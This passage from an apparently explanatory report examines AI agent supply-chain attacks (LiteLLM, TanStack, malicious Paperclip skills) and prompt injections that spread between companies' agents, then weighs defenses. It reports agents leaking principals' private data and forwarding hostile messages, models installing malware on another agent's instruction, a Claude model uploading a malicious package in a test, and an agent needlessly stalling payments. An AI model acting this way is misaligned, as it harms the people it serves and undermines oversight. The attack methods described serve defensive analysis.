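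npm accepted each new version because it came from an account with the right credentials, and many developers' computers installed it because it was the newest. Versions of the worm have kept appearing. According to Zorz, one that reached PyPI, the main registry for Python, in June 2026 attacked packages with MCP-related names and looked for the keys of AI coding assistants.

### Attacks on the tools that agents use

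LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use language models from many companies. In March 2026, hackers compromised Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws, and through it obtained a token for publishing LiteLLM. On March 24 they uploaded two versions that stole credentials from the computers that installed them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads of these versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before the registry blocked them. PyPI compared this with LiteLLM's usual 15 to 20 million installations a week and estimated that 40 to 50% of installations fetched whatever version was newest.

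Many of the people affected had not chosen LiteLLM. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites an analysis by Daniel Hnyk that found 2,337 other packages depending on it, 88% of which would have accepted the infected versions. Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, fewer than PyPI did. A developer at FutureSearch installed an MCP plugin that installed LiteLLM, and a bug in the malware made the computer run out of memory and crash. According to asadani (2026), that crash led to the discovery of the attack, which had started at Trivy, three steps from the developer. Mercor, which recruits people to train AI models, confirmed a security incident tied to the infected packages, TechInformed reported.

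A second attack that summer used skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The agent follows the instructions with all of its own permissions. Snyk, a security company, found that anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub, a large marketplace that had no security review or signing.

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs an attack on another marketplace, skills.sh. On July 2, 2026, the attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to a GitHub account with a similar name. The marketplace listed the copy's skills by July 5, when they were still harmless. On July 11, the attacker added a setup guide that told agents to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The program searched for credentials in as many as 127 places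 on a computer. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, and an agent opened the setup guide only when it needed to install Paperclip.

The skills were among the marketplace's most popular that same day. They stayed up until August 2, when Zenity reported them and their hosts removed them within 12 hours. By then their counters showed a combined total of more than 1.7 million installations, including repeats. Zenity does not know how many people or companies the attack affected. The LiteLLM case is therefore more serious in terms of confirmed harm, but the skills were live for about 200 times as long. The same attacker also put two packages on PyPI in July, where researchers caught one in under two hours and the other in under one. PyPI has volunteers who know what to look for and a fast way for them to report it, which the newer marketplaces had not yet built.

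The security company OX found no vetting by marketplaces across 15,465 public MCP servers, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). Scanners offer limited protection. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports several ways around Cisco's skill scanner. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, describes a harmless test skill that got past Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners and, according to the firm that made it, reached 26,000 agents. In December, The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) described servers that launched their malware before the agent called any tool, so a rule about which tools an agent may call would not have prevented the launch.

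Sometimes the agent itself chooses a malicious component. In the commentary *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), Mario Vuksan of the security company ReversingLabs describes attackers who wrote a package's documentation to persuade AI coding assistants rather than people. One assistant added the package to a cryptocurrency trading project. Agents can also be the source of malicious packages. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that a Claude model uploaded one to a public registry during a test.

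### What the available checks prove

Four checks come up often in advice on supply chain security. They would have stopped fewer of these attacks than a buyer might hope.

| Check | SolarWinds | Drift | npm worm, 2025 | LiteLLM | Paperclip skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software bill of materials | No | No | No, but faster cleanup | No, but faster cleanup | No |
| Signed build provenance | No | No | Yes, where projects used it | Only if the project had used it | No |
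| Versions pinned by hash | Only by delaying the update | No | Yes, for existing users | Yes, for existing users | Yes, for copies from before July 11 |
| Signed tool definitions | No | No | No | No | Partly |

A software bill of materials lists the components that the producer says are in a program. It is useful when someone announces that one of those components is infected. With a bill for each of its agents, the supplier could find out in minutes whether any used LiteLLM. But the list doesn't show that the components are safe. Orion's backdoor was in SolarWinds' own code, so a list of outside components would have looked normal. The list can also go out of date quickly, and it usually leaves out connected accounts such as Drift's.

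Build provenance is a signed record of which source code a program came from and which system built it. SLSA is a set of standards for such records, and Sigstore is a service that signs them with short-lived certificates tied to the identity of the person or system that did the build. If an attacker steals a developer's password and publishes an infected package from a laptop, the package won't have a record from the project's usual build system. The 2025 worm mostly worked this way. So did the attack on LiteLLM, whose infected versions bypassed the project's build process, but LiteLLM had not yet adopted the registry's system for provenance records, so its users had no record to require.

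An attack in May 2026 showed the limits of provenance. TanStack is a family of widely used JavaScript packages. As SLSA (2026) explains, the attacker got inside TanStack's own build process in three steps:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automatic check ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the release process also used.
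3. When the release process loaded the cache, the attacker's code ran inside it, took an identity token from the computer's memory and used it to publish.

The attacker published 84 infected versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The worm they carried then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. All 84 versions had valid provenance records that accurately named TanStack's repository and build process, so a user who checked for both would have accepted the packages.

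SLSA has levels for this reason. At level 2, which npm's built-in records reach, a hosted system builds the program and signs the record. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot alter another's cache and that no build can reach the signing keys. SLSA's maintainers argue that a level 3 system would have prevented this attack, and they are probably right, since the second step depended on a shared cache. Level 3 wouldn't have protected SolarWinds' customers if the attackers had controlled the build system itself. To detect the tampering, someone would have had to rebuild Orion from source on a separate machine and compare the two copies. They would have differed because the source was clean, but this check works only if untampered builds of the same source are identical.

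Simple monitoring might have worked as well as either level. Both of TanStack's infected releases came from build runs that failed, so an alert on any failed run that still published something would have caught them within minutes. Instead, an outside researcher noticed them within 20 minutes, according to *Postmortem*, the project's own account (Linsley, 2026).

Pinning means installing one fixed version rather than the newest. If the pin includes a hash of the file, it proves that today's copy is identical to the one somebody chose earlier, but not that the earlier copy was good. Companies that had pinned LiteLLM and everything that depended on it were not at risk on March 24.

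Pinning a server to one release often leaves its dependencies free to change. James Lagermann of the security company Corelight watched an MCP server that an administrator had pinned this way. Over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one that handled encryption, because the program that started the server fetched fresh copies of them. Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers and found that the recommended installation of 23 of them could allow the same changes. A bill of materials for any of those 23 could be wrong within days.

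Corelight also tested the remedy by freezing five servers with hashes for every package. It started them 457 times over two weeks, and no package changed. But frozen software misses security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched. The worst case is software that nobody maintains any more. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that coding agents install abandoned MCP servers because those servers appear in their training data.

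PyPI recommends a compromise called a cooldown, in which computers don't install a package until it is, say, three days old. A three-day wait would have been enough to avoid the malicious LiteLLM and TanStack packages. It would have done nothing against SolarWinds, whose infected updates circulated for months, and little against the Paperclip skills, which were malicious for 22 days. Urgent security fixes need an exception.

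Signed tool definitions are the newest of the four and the least tested. Zhou and Zhang describe ETDI, in which a tool's provider signs each version of the tool's description, including the permissions the tool needs. The signature proves who published the description and that nobody has changed it since. An agent that had approved one version would notice a different one. That would have helped people who installed the Paperclip skills before July 11, provided that the signature covered the setup guide as well as the main file. Anyone who installed them later would have seen a valid signature from the attacker's account, whose name differed from the real one by three letters. LiteLLM would also have passed the signature check, because the MCP plugin's description stayed the same while the code beneath it changed.

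None of the four would have stopped the Drift thefts, because the thieves used real tokens for their intended purpose. Customers could have limited the damage by giving Drift access to fewer records and by accepting its tokens only from known internet addresses. Okta, an identity company that used Drift, reported that such an address list blocked an attempt on its Salesforce account.

The buyer can run very few of these checks on the supplier's agent because it can't see the software. The buyer can ask whether the supplier pins its agents' packages by hash, and which outside services can read the buyer's orders or messages. It can also require the supplier to report stolen credentials within a day and to say plainly that they were stolen. The buyer's surest protection is still to send the supplier's agent only the information the order requires, because a chat agent at the supplier can't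 leak details the supplier never received, such as a gate code.

### What the law already requires of subcontractors

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers what happens when a company hands a customer's data processing to another company. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on its behalf. Under Article 28, a processor may bring in another processor only with the controller's written authorization, which can be general or specific to one named company. If it is general, the processor must announce any addition or replacement beforehand so that the controller can object. In either case, the processor must bind the new one by contract to the same data protection duties, and it remains fully liable to the controller if the new one fails in them. These rules are close to Christianson's view that trust should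 pass on only by consent, combined with his guarantee, Trust*.

Suppose the buyer hires the supplier to manage its stock of valves, and gives the supplier's agent the names and phone numbers of its dock staff to arrange deliveries. The supplier is then probably a processor for that list. If it passes the list to the carrier's agent for the same purpose, the carrier becomes another processor. The supplier first needs the buyer's authorization and a contract with the carrier that repeats the buyer's terms. If the carrier's agent posts the phone numbers online, the buyer can claim from the supplier. If the carrier shares the list with the warehouse, the same conditions apply. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that controllers should always have the names of all their processors readily available, however far down the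 chain, so the buyer should be able to name the warehouse.

In an ordinary sale, Article 28 may not apply. A supplier that uses a contact's phone number to deliver its own goods generally decides how to use it, which makes the supplier a controller with its own duties. The article also covers only personal data, so it does not protect a gate code or a price list.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. It covers digital services whether or not they involve personal data, and it is strictest about those that support a critical or important function. For these, the contract must state whether the provider may subcontract and on what conditions. Under more detailed rules that followed in July 2025, a bank must first assess whether the provider can choose and monitor its subcontractors well. The provider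 must give notice of material changes and wait until the bank approves them or the notice period ends without an objection. If the provider makes a change before then or despite an objection, the bank may end the contract. The bank also keeps a register that ranks each company by its place in the chain, much like a hop count, with the direct provider at 1 and its subcontractor at 2.

| Question | GDPR, Article 28 | DORA, for critical functions |
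|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Personal data that a processor handles for someone else | Digital services to financial firms |
| Who must agree to a subcontractor? | The controller, specifically or in general | The financial firm, under the terms of its contract |
| Can the customer object to a change? | Yes | Yes, and it may end the contract if the provider ignores the objection |
| Who answers for a failure? | The first processor, to the controller | The firm remains responsible to its regulators |

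DORA would not apply to a manufacturer buying valves, but it would apply if the buyer were a bank and the supplier ran its payment system. The supplier could then let its agent use another company's agent for part of that work only if the bank had allowed such subcontracting, checked the arrangement and had time to object. These requirements would not apply to a bank that used the carrier only to deliver furniture, since trucking isn't a digital service.

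Both laws assume that a person chooses the subcontractor and that there is time to discuss the choice. But suppose the usual carrier has no truck on Thursday, and the supplier's agent searches a public directory, finds another carrier's agent and sends it the delivery details, all within ten seconds. Nobody has warned the buyer or given it a chance to object. The supplier has not assessed the new carrier or signed a contract that passes on the buyer's terms. In Reid and colleagues' terms, the supplier's agent has moved from a federated setting, where shared rules bind the parties, to an open one.

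The choice may be even less visible. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that can either process records itself or send them to a hosted service. Both routes produce the same report, but the second discloses the records to another company, and permission to read them doesn't include permission to send them. If the records contain personal data, the agent may have brought in a new data processor without anybody at the supplier deciding to.

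The supplier is still liable for a subcontractor that its software chose, since Article 28 makes no exception for this. To meet the duties that must come before the choice, the supplier can select carriers in advance. It could assess forty carriers, sign contracts with them and give the buyer the list, and its agent could then pick any of them in a few seconds. The supplier would add new names only after a notice period. The list should also include hosted tools and model providers, because they may see the same data. If none of the forty carriers has a truck on Thursday, the agent should stop and ask a person, even though the valves may then arrive late.

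## Stopping hostile instructions from spreading between agents

A list of forty assessed carriers limits whom the supplier's agent may hire, but not what those carriers' agents read. Suppose the warehouse's agent looks up storage rules for industrial valves on a trade website where somebody has hidden an instruction for AI agents. If the warehouse's agent copies the instruction into a delivery note, it can be repeated in the carrier's status report and then in the supplier's summary. The buyer's agent, which has access to the purchase contract and the gate code, then reads it. All four companies are honest, and every identity check passes because each agent sent the message it signed.

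Ordinary software verifies the supplier's signature and then passes the text to a language model, which still has to identify its source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) studied how models do this by wrapping one command to steal a file in 212 different ways and measuring how strongly the model's internal state treated each version as coming from its user. In 1,000 attempts, the versions that scored higher succeeded more often, and an attacker can easily forge the cues that raise the score.

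### From one agent to the next

An injection that works on one agent doesn't necessarily spread. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) distinguishes an agent whose memory holds the attacker's goal from one whose memory also holds enough of the instructions to pass the attack on. If the warehouse's agent leaks its own price list but leaves the hidden line out of the delivery note, the attack doesn't reach the other three companies.

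*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) stud
ies prompts that instruct each agent to copy them to the next. These self-replicating prompts did more damage than ordinary injections in most of the scenarios tested. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they spread faster when all the agents shared one message history than when each saw only some of the messages. In networks without a central agent, the spread was slow at first, then rapid, then slow again as fewer uninfected agents remained. The systems tested were simple, and the tests on Claude models were preliminary.

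Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a larger test, on an internal company platform with more than 100 agents running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. Each agent worked for one person, and some people had more than one agent. The researchers sent one hostile message to one agent in a test group of six. All six disclosed private data about their principals' wallets and forwarded the message. It returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits, and used over 100 language model calls at the victims' expense.

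In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how self-spreading messages pass between agents, across more models and over longer chains. They had a language model write the messages, kept the ones that spread best, and repeated the process. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one of them started with the message. A message promoting AI dominance over humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless messages, such as one about loving whales, spread more widely.

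In the second experiment, two agents met, exchanged messages and then lost their memory of the conversation, keeping only their files. Infected agents then met new agents. Some messages contained instructions to act, ranging from advertising a cryptocurrency in a text file to deleting a user's files. The infection rate for these messages dropped slightly at the second hop, then stayed roughly constant along the chain.

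The rate depended heavily on where an agent stored the message. In 88% of infections, the agent wrote it into a file that the software loads into the agent's instructions at every startup. Those agents infected the next one 55% of the time. Agents that saved the message in another file infected the next one only 17% of the time, mostly because they never mentioned it. At 55% per hop, a message from the warehouse would reach the buyer about one time in six. A company can probably lower that chance considerably by not letting agents edit their own standing instructions.

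Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in this experiment too, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant. But GPT-5.4, which had resisted the message about AI dominance, was about as susceptible to the action messages as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These messages presented the action as useful, so a model that rejects an openly harmful idea may still accept a harmful task.

### Do agents obey other agents more than people?

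Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried three ways to get 18 models to install malware. Seventeen models ran the command at least once when it came directly from a user, 15 when it was hidden in a document, and all 18 when another agent read the document and passed the command on. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

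The results don't quite support that. Each model faced up to 18 attempts by each route and counted as vulnerable if a single one succeeded. A model that ran the malware on one attempt in five would have had a 98% chance of getting the same result as a model that ran it every time. The routes therefore differ only in that one model resisted the user and three resisted the document. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out the other agent's instructions, so it was more like a subordinate than a trading partner. The models also date from mid-2025 or earlier.

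*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test, with honest mistakes instead of attacks. An agent that already had the evidence to answer a question also received another agent's answer. Across five models and five sets of tasks, the message changed 297 of the 2,667 answers (11%) that the agent would otherwise have got right. In the worst combination of model and task, the figure was 32%. In 77 of the 82 changes that the researchers examined, the agent had adopted the other agent's specific wrong answer.

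They then changed the label on the message. On the set of questions with enough data to compare, labeling it as from a "teammate", labeling it as from an "unverified tool", and leaving it unlabeled produced no detectable difference. An explicit instruction to put the evidence first didn't help either. The agents seem to have responded to the message's content rather than its label.

*Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) tested ten models by placing the same malicious instruction in different channels. Models built for use as agents followed it 52.5% of the time when it came in a user's message and they had tools available, and about 41% of the time when it came in a tool's description. For general-purpose models, the figures were 77.7% and about 41%. If models were especially vulnerable to instructions from machine sources, we would expect them to follow the tool descriptions more often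 than the user messages.

In other experiments, the relationship between two agents does matter. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents in a lower-status role complied more often with unsafe requests. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) assigned models a level of trust in their peers from 0 to 100, and the models resisted wrong answers least at 100. Names can also mislead agents. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a coordinating agent chose which other agents to consult. It obtained a risky response in 25.9% of tasks when it saw each agent's true model family name, and in 74.6% when the researchers swapped the names.

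There is no good evidence that models generally obey other agents more than they obey people. Some evidence suggests, though, that an agent becomes easier to mislead when someone tells it to trust or serve another agent. The buyer should therefore record its approval of the supplier in its access control software rather than telling its agent that the supplier is a trusted partner.

### Chains, hubs and shared memory

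The shape of a network affects how far an instruction can travel. When Papadopoulos and colleagues let the first agent in their coding team contact only one other, few of the remaining agents adopted the message, because it usually failed at the second hop. This result favors chains over fully connected networks, in which every agent can contact every other. However, the researchers had developed those messages in the fully connected network, and their second experiment showed that an attacker could develop one for a chain.

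A star network, in which every agent communicates through a hub, is risky because the hub can pass an attack to everyone, but it is also easy to cut by blocking the hub. *BlindGuard* (2025), which proposes a way to detect compromised agents, describes a case where the detector wrongly flagged an innocent hub and blocked its outgoing messages. The attack still stopped because the outer agents had no links to each other. In a network with irregular links, a wrong answer could still reach other agents by a path that avoids the blocked one.

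The differences between network shapes are hard to measure precisely. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) compared a star, a chain and a fully connected network, using five agents and 20 trials for each. If an attack succeeds in 10 of 20 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

The supplier in the valve order is a hub for all its customers, though the buyer sees only a chain. If the supplier's agent keeps one memory for sixty customers, a line from one delivery note could end up in messages to any of them. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that shared memory also makes an attack much harder to undo. The buyer can ask the supplier to keep a separate memory for each customer. It can also stop its own agent that reads suppliers' messages from writing to agents that don't need those messages.

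### From the laboratory to Moltbook

Hostile messages would probably spread less often among ordinary business agents than they did in these experiments. Most of the agents in Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains had no work to do, could talk for ten or more turns, and could rewrite their own instructions. Agents with a task spread the messages less, mainly because the work distracted them. In a local copy of Moltbook, the social network for agents, the researchers could not produce a message that spread through posts alone. They had moderate success with Gemini 3 Flash, but only by adding a script that overwrote the agent's instructions.

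Attacks also succeed much less often on models they weren't designed for. *A2M* (2026) describes attacks through MCP tools that succeeded 74.4% of the time on GLM-4.6, the model they were designed for, but 24.5% on average on four others. On GPT-5, they failed completely in two scenarios and succeeded 22% of the time in the third. Attacks are therefore harder to design without knowing which model the supplier uses, though an attacker has only a limited number of popular models to prepare for.

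*Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) found prompt injections in 506 of the 19,802 posts (2.6%) collected from the real Moltbook over 72 hours at the end of January 2026. A single account wrote 60 of the 506, nearly all identical, asking agents to vote for a post and follow certain accounts.

These were attempts, and the study didn't measure how many agents followed the instructions. In *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, an article from Simula, the research institute where both work, Gautam says that agents "do what they are told". Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook activity for messages that spread themselves. They found several attempts but no evidence that any had been very successful.

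The number of injection attempts researchers find depends on what they count and when. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), a paper by a master's student, classified 13,799 of 137,014 items from Moltbook as injections, or about 10%. An earlier, smaller sample gave a higher rate, which Keane attributes to one very active account.

A post could also turn hostile after someone had vetted it. Reid and colleagues mention a flaw that let people edit existing posts without logging in, and SecurityWeek reported that the security company Wiz found an exposed key that let anyone read and change Moltbook's entire database.

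Moltbook's agents belonged to thousands of different people, so the attempts there crossed from one owner to another. Microsoft's message spread between agents with different principals inside one company. The malicious Paperclip skills reached agents at other organizations through a marketplace, not through a chain of agents. None of these cases documents the route in the valve order, where a hostile line passes from one company's agent through a second company's agent and does damage at a third.

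### Will better models resist?

Some models already resist hostile instructions well. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to the injections that worked on smaller models in Microsoft's simulated market. If models keep improving, perhaps the buyer can wait for a better one.

But a model's capability is a poor guide to how well it resists hostile instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains and GPT-5.4 was not. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) reports that attacks on the planning stage of an agent's work succeeded 50.7% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 43.7% against a Claude Haiku model. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents that handle email, travel, banking and chat. Newer models are now on the market, so a buyer should look for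 test results on the exact model it plans to use.

Agents better trained against known attacks may also remain vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. Huang and colleagues used 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 strange bargaining strategies. In one, the buyer claimed that a mathematical limit in its payment software prevented it from offering more. The seller, running on GPT-5.1, valued its coffee beans at $4 each. It never sold at a loss in 1,000 rounds against a buyer without such strategies, but it sometimes did against a buyer that used them. The researchers suspect that safety training concentrates on tricks that would fool a person. These were negotiating tactics, not hidden instructions, but a hostile delivery note could use the same kind of argument.

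A low success rate can also be partly luck. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) found that GPT-4o ignored the instruction in 81.3% of failed attacks and explicitly refused it in only 0.7%. GPT-5.4 refused more often but still ignored the instruction in 66.8%. GPT-5.4 was 2.6 times as likely to follow an instruction in a software project's documentation as the same instruction elsewhere. An agent that overlooks a line in a delivery note might therefore follow the same line in an instruction manual.

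Even an agent that very rarely follows hostile instructions leaves some risk, because attackers can easily try many times. If an agent follows only one hostile line in 1,000, an attacker who gets such lines into 5,000 delivery notes can expect five successes. The buyer should still choose a resistant model, since its own agent is the last to read the line before it can harm the buyer. But the buyer should also limit the harm that can result when the model fails.

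### Filters and warnings

One common defense is a filter that looks for injections and blocks them. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested one such filter, PIGuard, with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter cut the success rate of fixed attacks from less than 10% to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that adapted to the filter succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than fixed attacks did without it, so the filter gave this model little protection against a determined attacker.

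Blocking a message also removes any true information in it. Gong and colleagues found that removing wrong messages improved accuracy by 1.7 to 10.9 percentage points, depending on the task, while removing correct ones reduced it by 20.7 to 25.4 points. For a detector to do more good than harm, about 66% of the messages it flagged would have to be wrong in one task, and about 94% in another.

Warning the agents takes much less effort. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions, and the agents became almost completely immune. The researchers could not develop messages that got around the warning, and some of the warned agents even persuaded infected ones to delete the message. Any company can add such a paragraph in a few minutes, and it should. But the warning was about messages that spread themselves, so it may not stop a single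 instruction to send somebody the purchase contract.

An agent can also appear safe because it does very little. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default instructions, but the agent often put off payments when the user hadn't given every detail. The researchers had to tell it to act without asking questions before they could test their own defense properly. A buyer comparing agents should ask how many legitimate orders each one completed, as well as how many attacks it resisted.

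### Fixed formats and a reader that can't act

The warehouse doesn't need to write a paragraph to request its $600. The companies could agree on a form:

| Field | What the software accepts |
|---|---|
| Order | The number of an open order |
| Company requesting payment | A name on the approved list |
| Reason | One of twelve codes, such as "overweight pallets" |
| Weight | A number from 0 to 30,000 kilograms |
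| Amount | A number from 0 to 1,000 dollars |

This form has no room for a hidden instruction, but a dishonest warehouse can still enter a false weight. The companies must also agree on the form and keep it updated, and some events, such as an accident that damages the warehouse, won't fit. A box for "other comments" would let the warehouse explain these events, but it would also let free text back in, so only a person or a separate reader should see it, never the buyer's agent.

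A quarantined reader is an agent that can read outside text but has no permission to act on it. It might extract the weight and the amount from the delivery note and pass those two numbers to the agent that handles orders. If the hidden line takes over the reader, the reader has no contract to leak and no account to spend from. Reid and colleagues suggest having such an agent paraphrase outside text before other agents see it.

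Paraphrasing alone is a weak version of this defense, since a paraphrase can still contain an instruction. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that many ideological messages changed as agents paraphrased them. Sometimes the original ideology disappeared after a few hops, but the message kept spreading just as well. The reader should therefore return numbers and codes wherever possible, and ordinary software should check that they are within the allowed range. The main drawbacks are an extra model call for each document and the loss of details that nobody thought to ask for. For example, if three valves are listed as cracked in the note but the form has no field for damage, the buyer won't find out until the valves arrive.

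### Labels that software enforces

When a job needs free text, the buyer can label each piece with its origin and keep the label attached as the text moves through the buyer's systems. Security engineers call this taint tracing. If the buyer's agent uses the warehouse's note in a summary, the summary is also labeled as outside material. After an attack, the labels help the buyer find everything the hostile line affected.

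Lee and Tiwari tested a simple marker on each message showing which agent had produced it. Together with other precautions, the markers significantly reduced infections. But a label may have little effect if only the model uses it, as Gong and colleagues found when they called a message an "unverified tool output". Ordinary software should enforce rules that the model can't override, such as never letting outside text supply the address to which the agent sends a contract. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that work this way, and note that the systems' guarantees depend on accurate labels and on good rules for when information may leave.

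The drawback is that labels accumulate. After a week, nearly every document the buyer's agent has written may draw on something from outside, and a strict rule would block most of its work. Somebody then has to decide when the software may remove a label. It could reasonably remove one from a weight that has passed a range check, but not from a paragraph just because the agent considers it harmless.

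Labels also tend to disappear when text passes between companies. The supplier's system may record that one sentence came from the warehouse, but the buyer receives only a single summary. Unless the two companies agree on a shared way to mark origins, the buyer should treat the whole summary as outside text.

### Narrow permissions and human approval

An agent that cannot open the purchase contract cannot leak it, even if the delivery note contains instructions to do so. The buyer could give one agent access to the dock schedule and another access to contracts, and block both from sending files outside the company. In some systems that Zhou and Zhang describe, an intermediary keeps the credentials and performs each permitted operation, so the agent never holds a key that an attacker could persuade it to reveal. Each separation adds work, because a job one agent could have finished alone now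 needs two agents and a handoff.

Narrower instructions also help. *AutoDojo* compared fully specified banking tasks with ones that left the agent to decide what to do. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no other defense, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on the most open tasks and 13.9% on the fully specified ones. "Pay invoice 4471 if it is under $700" is therefore safer than "deal with the supplier's invoices", though it takes longer to write.

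Enforcement can reduce the remaining risk, but it has to work with the model the agent uses. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* tested an enforcement layer that can abort an agent's run. Attack success fell from 50.7% to 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and from 43.7% to 2.5% for the Claude Haiku model. For Grok-4, it fell only from 76.8% to 47.3%, and in 87% of those runs the record showed no abort. A buyer that changed its agent's model but kept the same safeguards could lose most of the protection without noticing.

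A person should decide whether to take any step that the buyer can't undo. The person should see the exact details of the operation, such as the payee and the amount, because the agent's explanation may repeat what the attacker told it. One system in Zhou and Zhang's survey ties the approval to a standard description of the operation and carries out an operation only if it matches. An approval can also go out of date, so if the warehouse's bank details change while a payment is waiting, the buyer should ask the person again.

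Whoever checks a request must also use contact details that the buyer already has. On Microsoft's platform, the researchers created three agents with official-sounding names. Each told its target that the other two could confirm its story, so agents that tried to verify it were asking the attacker. Many agents complied, including one that received messages from all three within eight seconds and handed over details of its private conversations with five other agents.

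Approval takes people's time, so the buyer has to limit which requests need it. If its agents handle 200 requests a day and each takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all takes nearly seven hours, and whoever does it will soon be approving them without reading. If the buyer requires approval only for new payees, gate codes and payments over $500, such as the warehouse's $600 charge, there might be ten requests a day, which would take twenty minutes.

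## Deciding how many hops of trust to allow

Narrow permissions and human approval limit the harm a compromised contact can do to the buyer, but they don't eliminate it. The buyer still has to decide whether to trust only the supplier or also the carrier or the warehouse. Each extra hop adds firms that could be useful and firms that could do harm, and the buyer can put rough figures on both.

### What a longer reach is worth

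Suppose 40 companies want their agents to deal with one another. They would need 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 agreements if every pair signed its own, but only 40 memberships if they formed a federation. Adding a 41st company would take 40 more agreements, or one more membership in the federation.

The saving is smaller if most companies deal with only a few of the others. Suppose an agreement costs 4,000 euros and a membership costs 10,000. The 780 agreements would cost 3.12 million euros and the 40 memberships 400,000. But if each company has ten partners, the 200 agreements they need would cost 800,000 euros. With five partners each, the agreements would cost the same as the memberships. Members would also still have to vet the firms they rely on most.

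Real prices for adding a partner are harder to find. In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2025) argue that connecting two companies' systems has been so expensive that many useful connections never got built. AI agents can translate between data formats by themselves, which Marro and Torr say turns weeks of engineering into a handful of prompts. They don't estimate the total cost of adding a partner, and the saving they describe is only in engineering. An agent might learn the carrier's booking format in a minute, but its company would still have to find out whether the carrier locks its trucks. As connecting gets cheaper, vetting will make up more of the cost.

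Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic Economy*, expect the largest gains to come when markets reorganize around agents that communicate directly. They give the example of a woman who hesitates to change tax preparers because she would have to explain her finances again. If her agent could explain them, she could switch easily, and tax preparers would have to compete harder for her. The same could be true of a buyer that has used one carrier for years. They don't put a figure on the gain, so a company has to estimate its own. It could start by counting how often a load waited because no approved carrier had a truck, and working out what each delay cost.

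### How exposure grows with each hop

Suppose each company has ten partners, and only one chain of partners connects the buyer to any other company. Each of the buyer's partners then adds nine new companies, because its tenth partner is the buyer. Suppose also that attackers have an independent 1% chance of compromising each company in a given year.

| Limit | Companies within reach | Chance that attackers compromise at least one in a year |
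|---|---|---|
| One hop | 10 | 9.6% |
| Two hops | 100 | 63% |
| Three hops | 910 | 99.99% |

If each company independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of n companies is compromised is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Among all the companies within three hops of the buyer, at least one compromise is almost certain, but it may never reach the buyer. Whether it does depends on q, the chance that a compromise passes from one company to the next.

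A company infected by one partner can pass the problem to nine others. If q is the chance of infecting each one, it infects 9q of them on average. When q is below 1/9, or about 11%, each round of infections tends to be smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. Above that level, the problem can keep spreading.

At q = 0.05, the first victim infects an average of 0.5 of its ten partners, and each later victim infects 0.45 more. The total is 0.5 / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.9 further companies. At q = 0.2, the first victim infects an average of 2 partners, those infect 3.6 more, and those infect about 6.5. On average the outbreak keeps growing until it runs out of partners to infect, although about 18% of outbreaks would die out early by chance. The 55% per hop that Papadopoulos and colleagues measured in the laboratory is far above the threshold.

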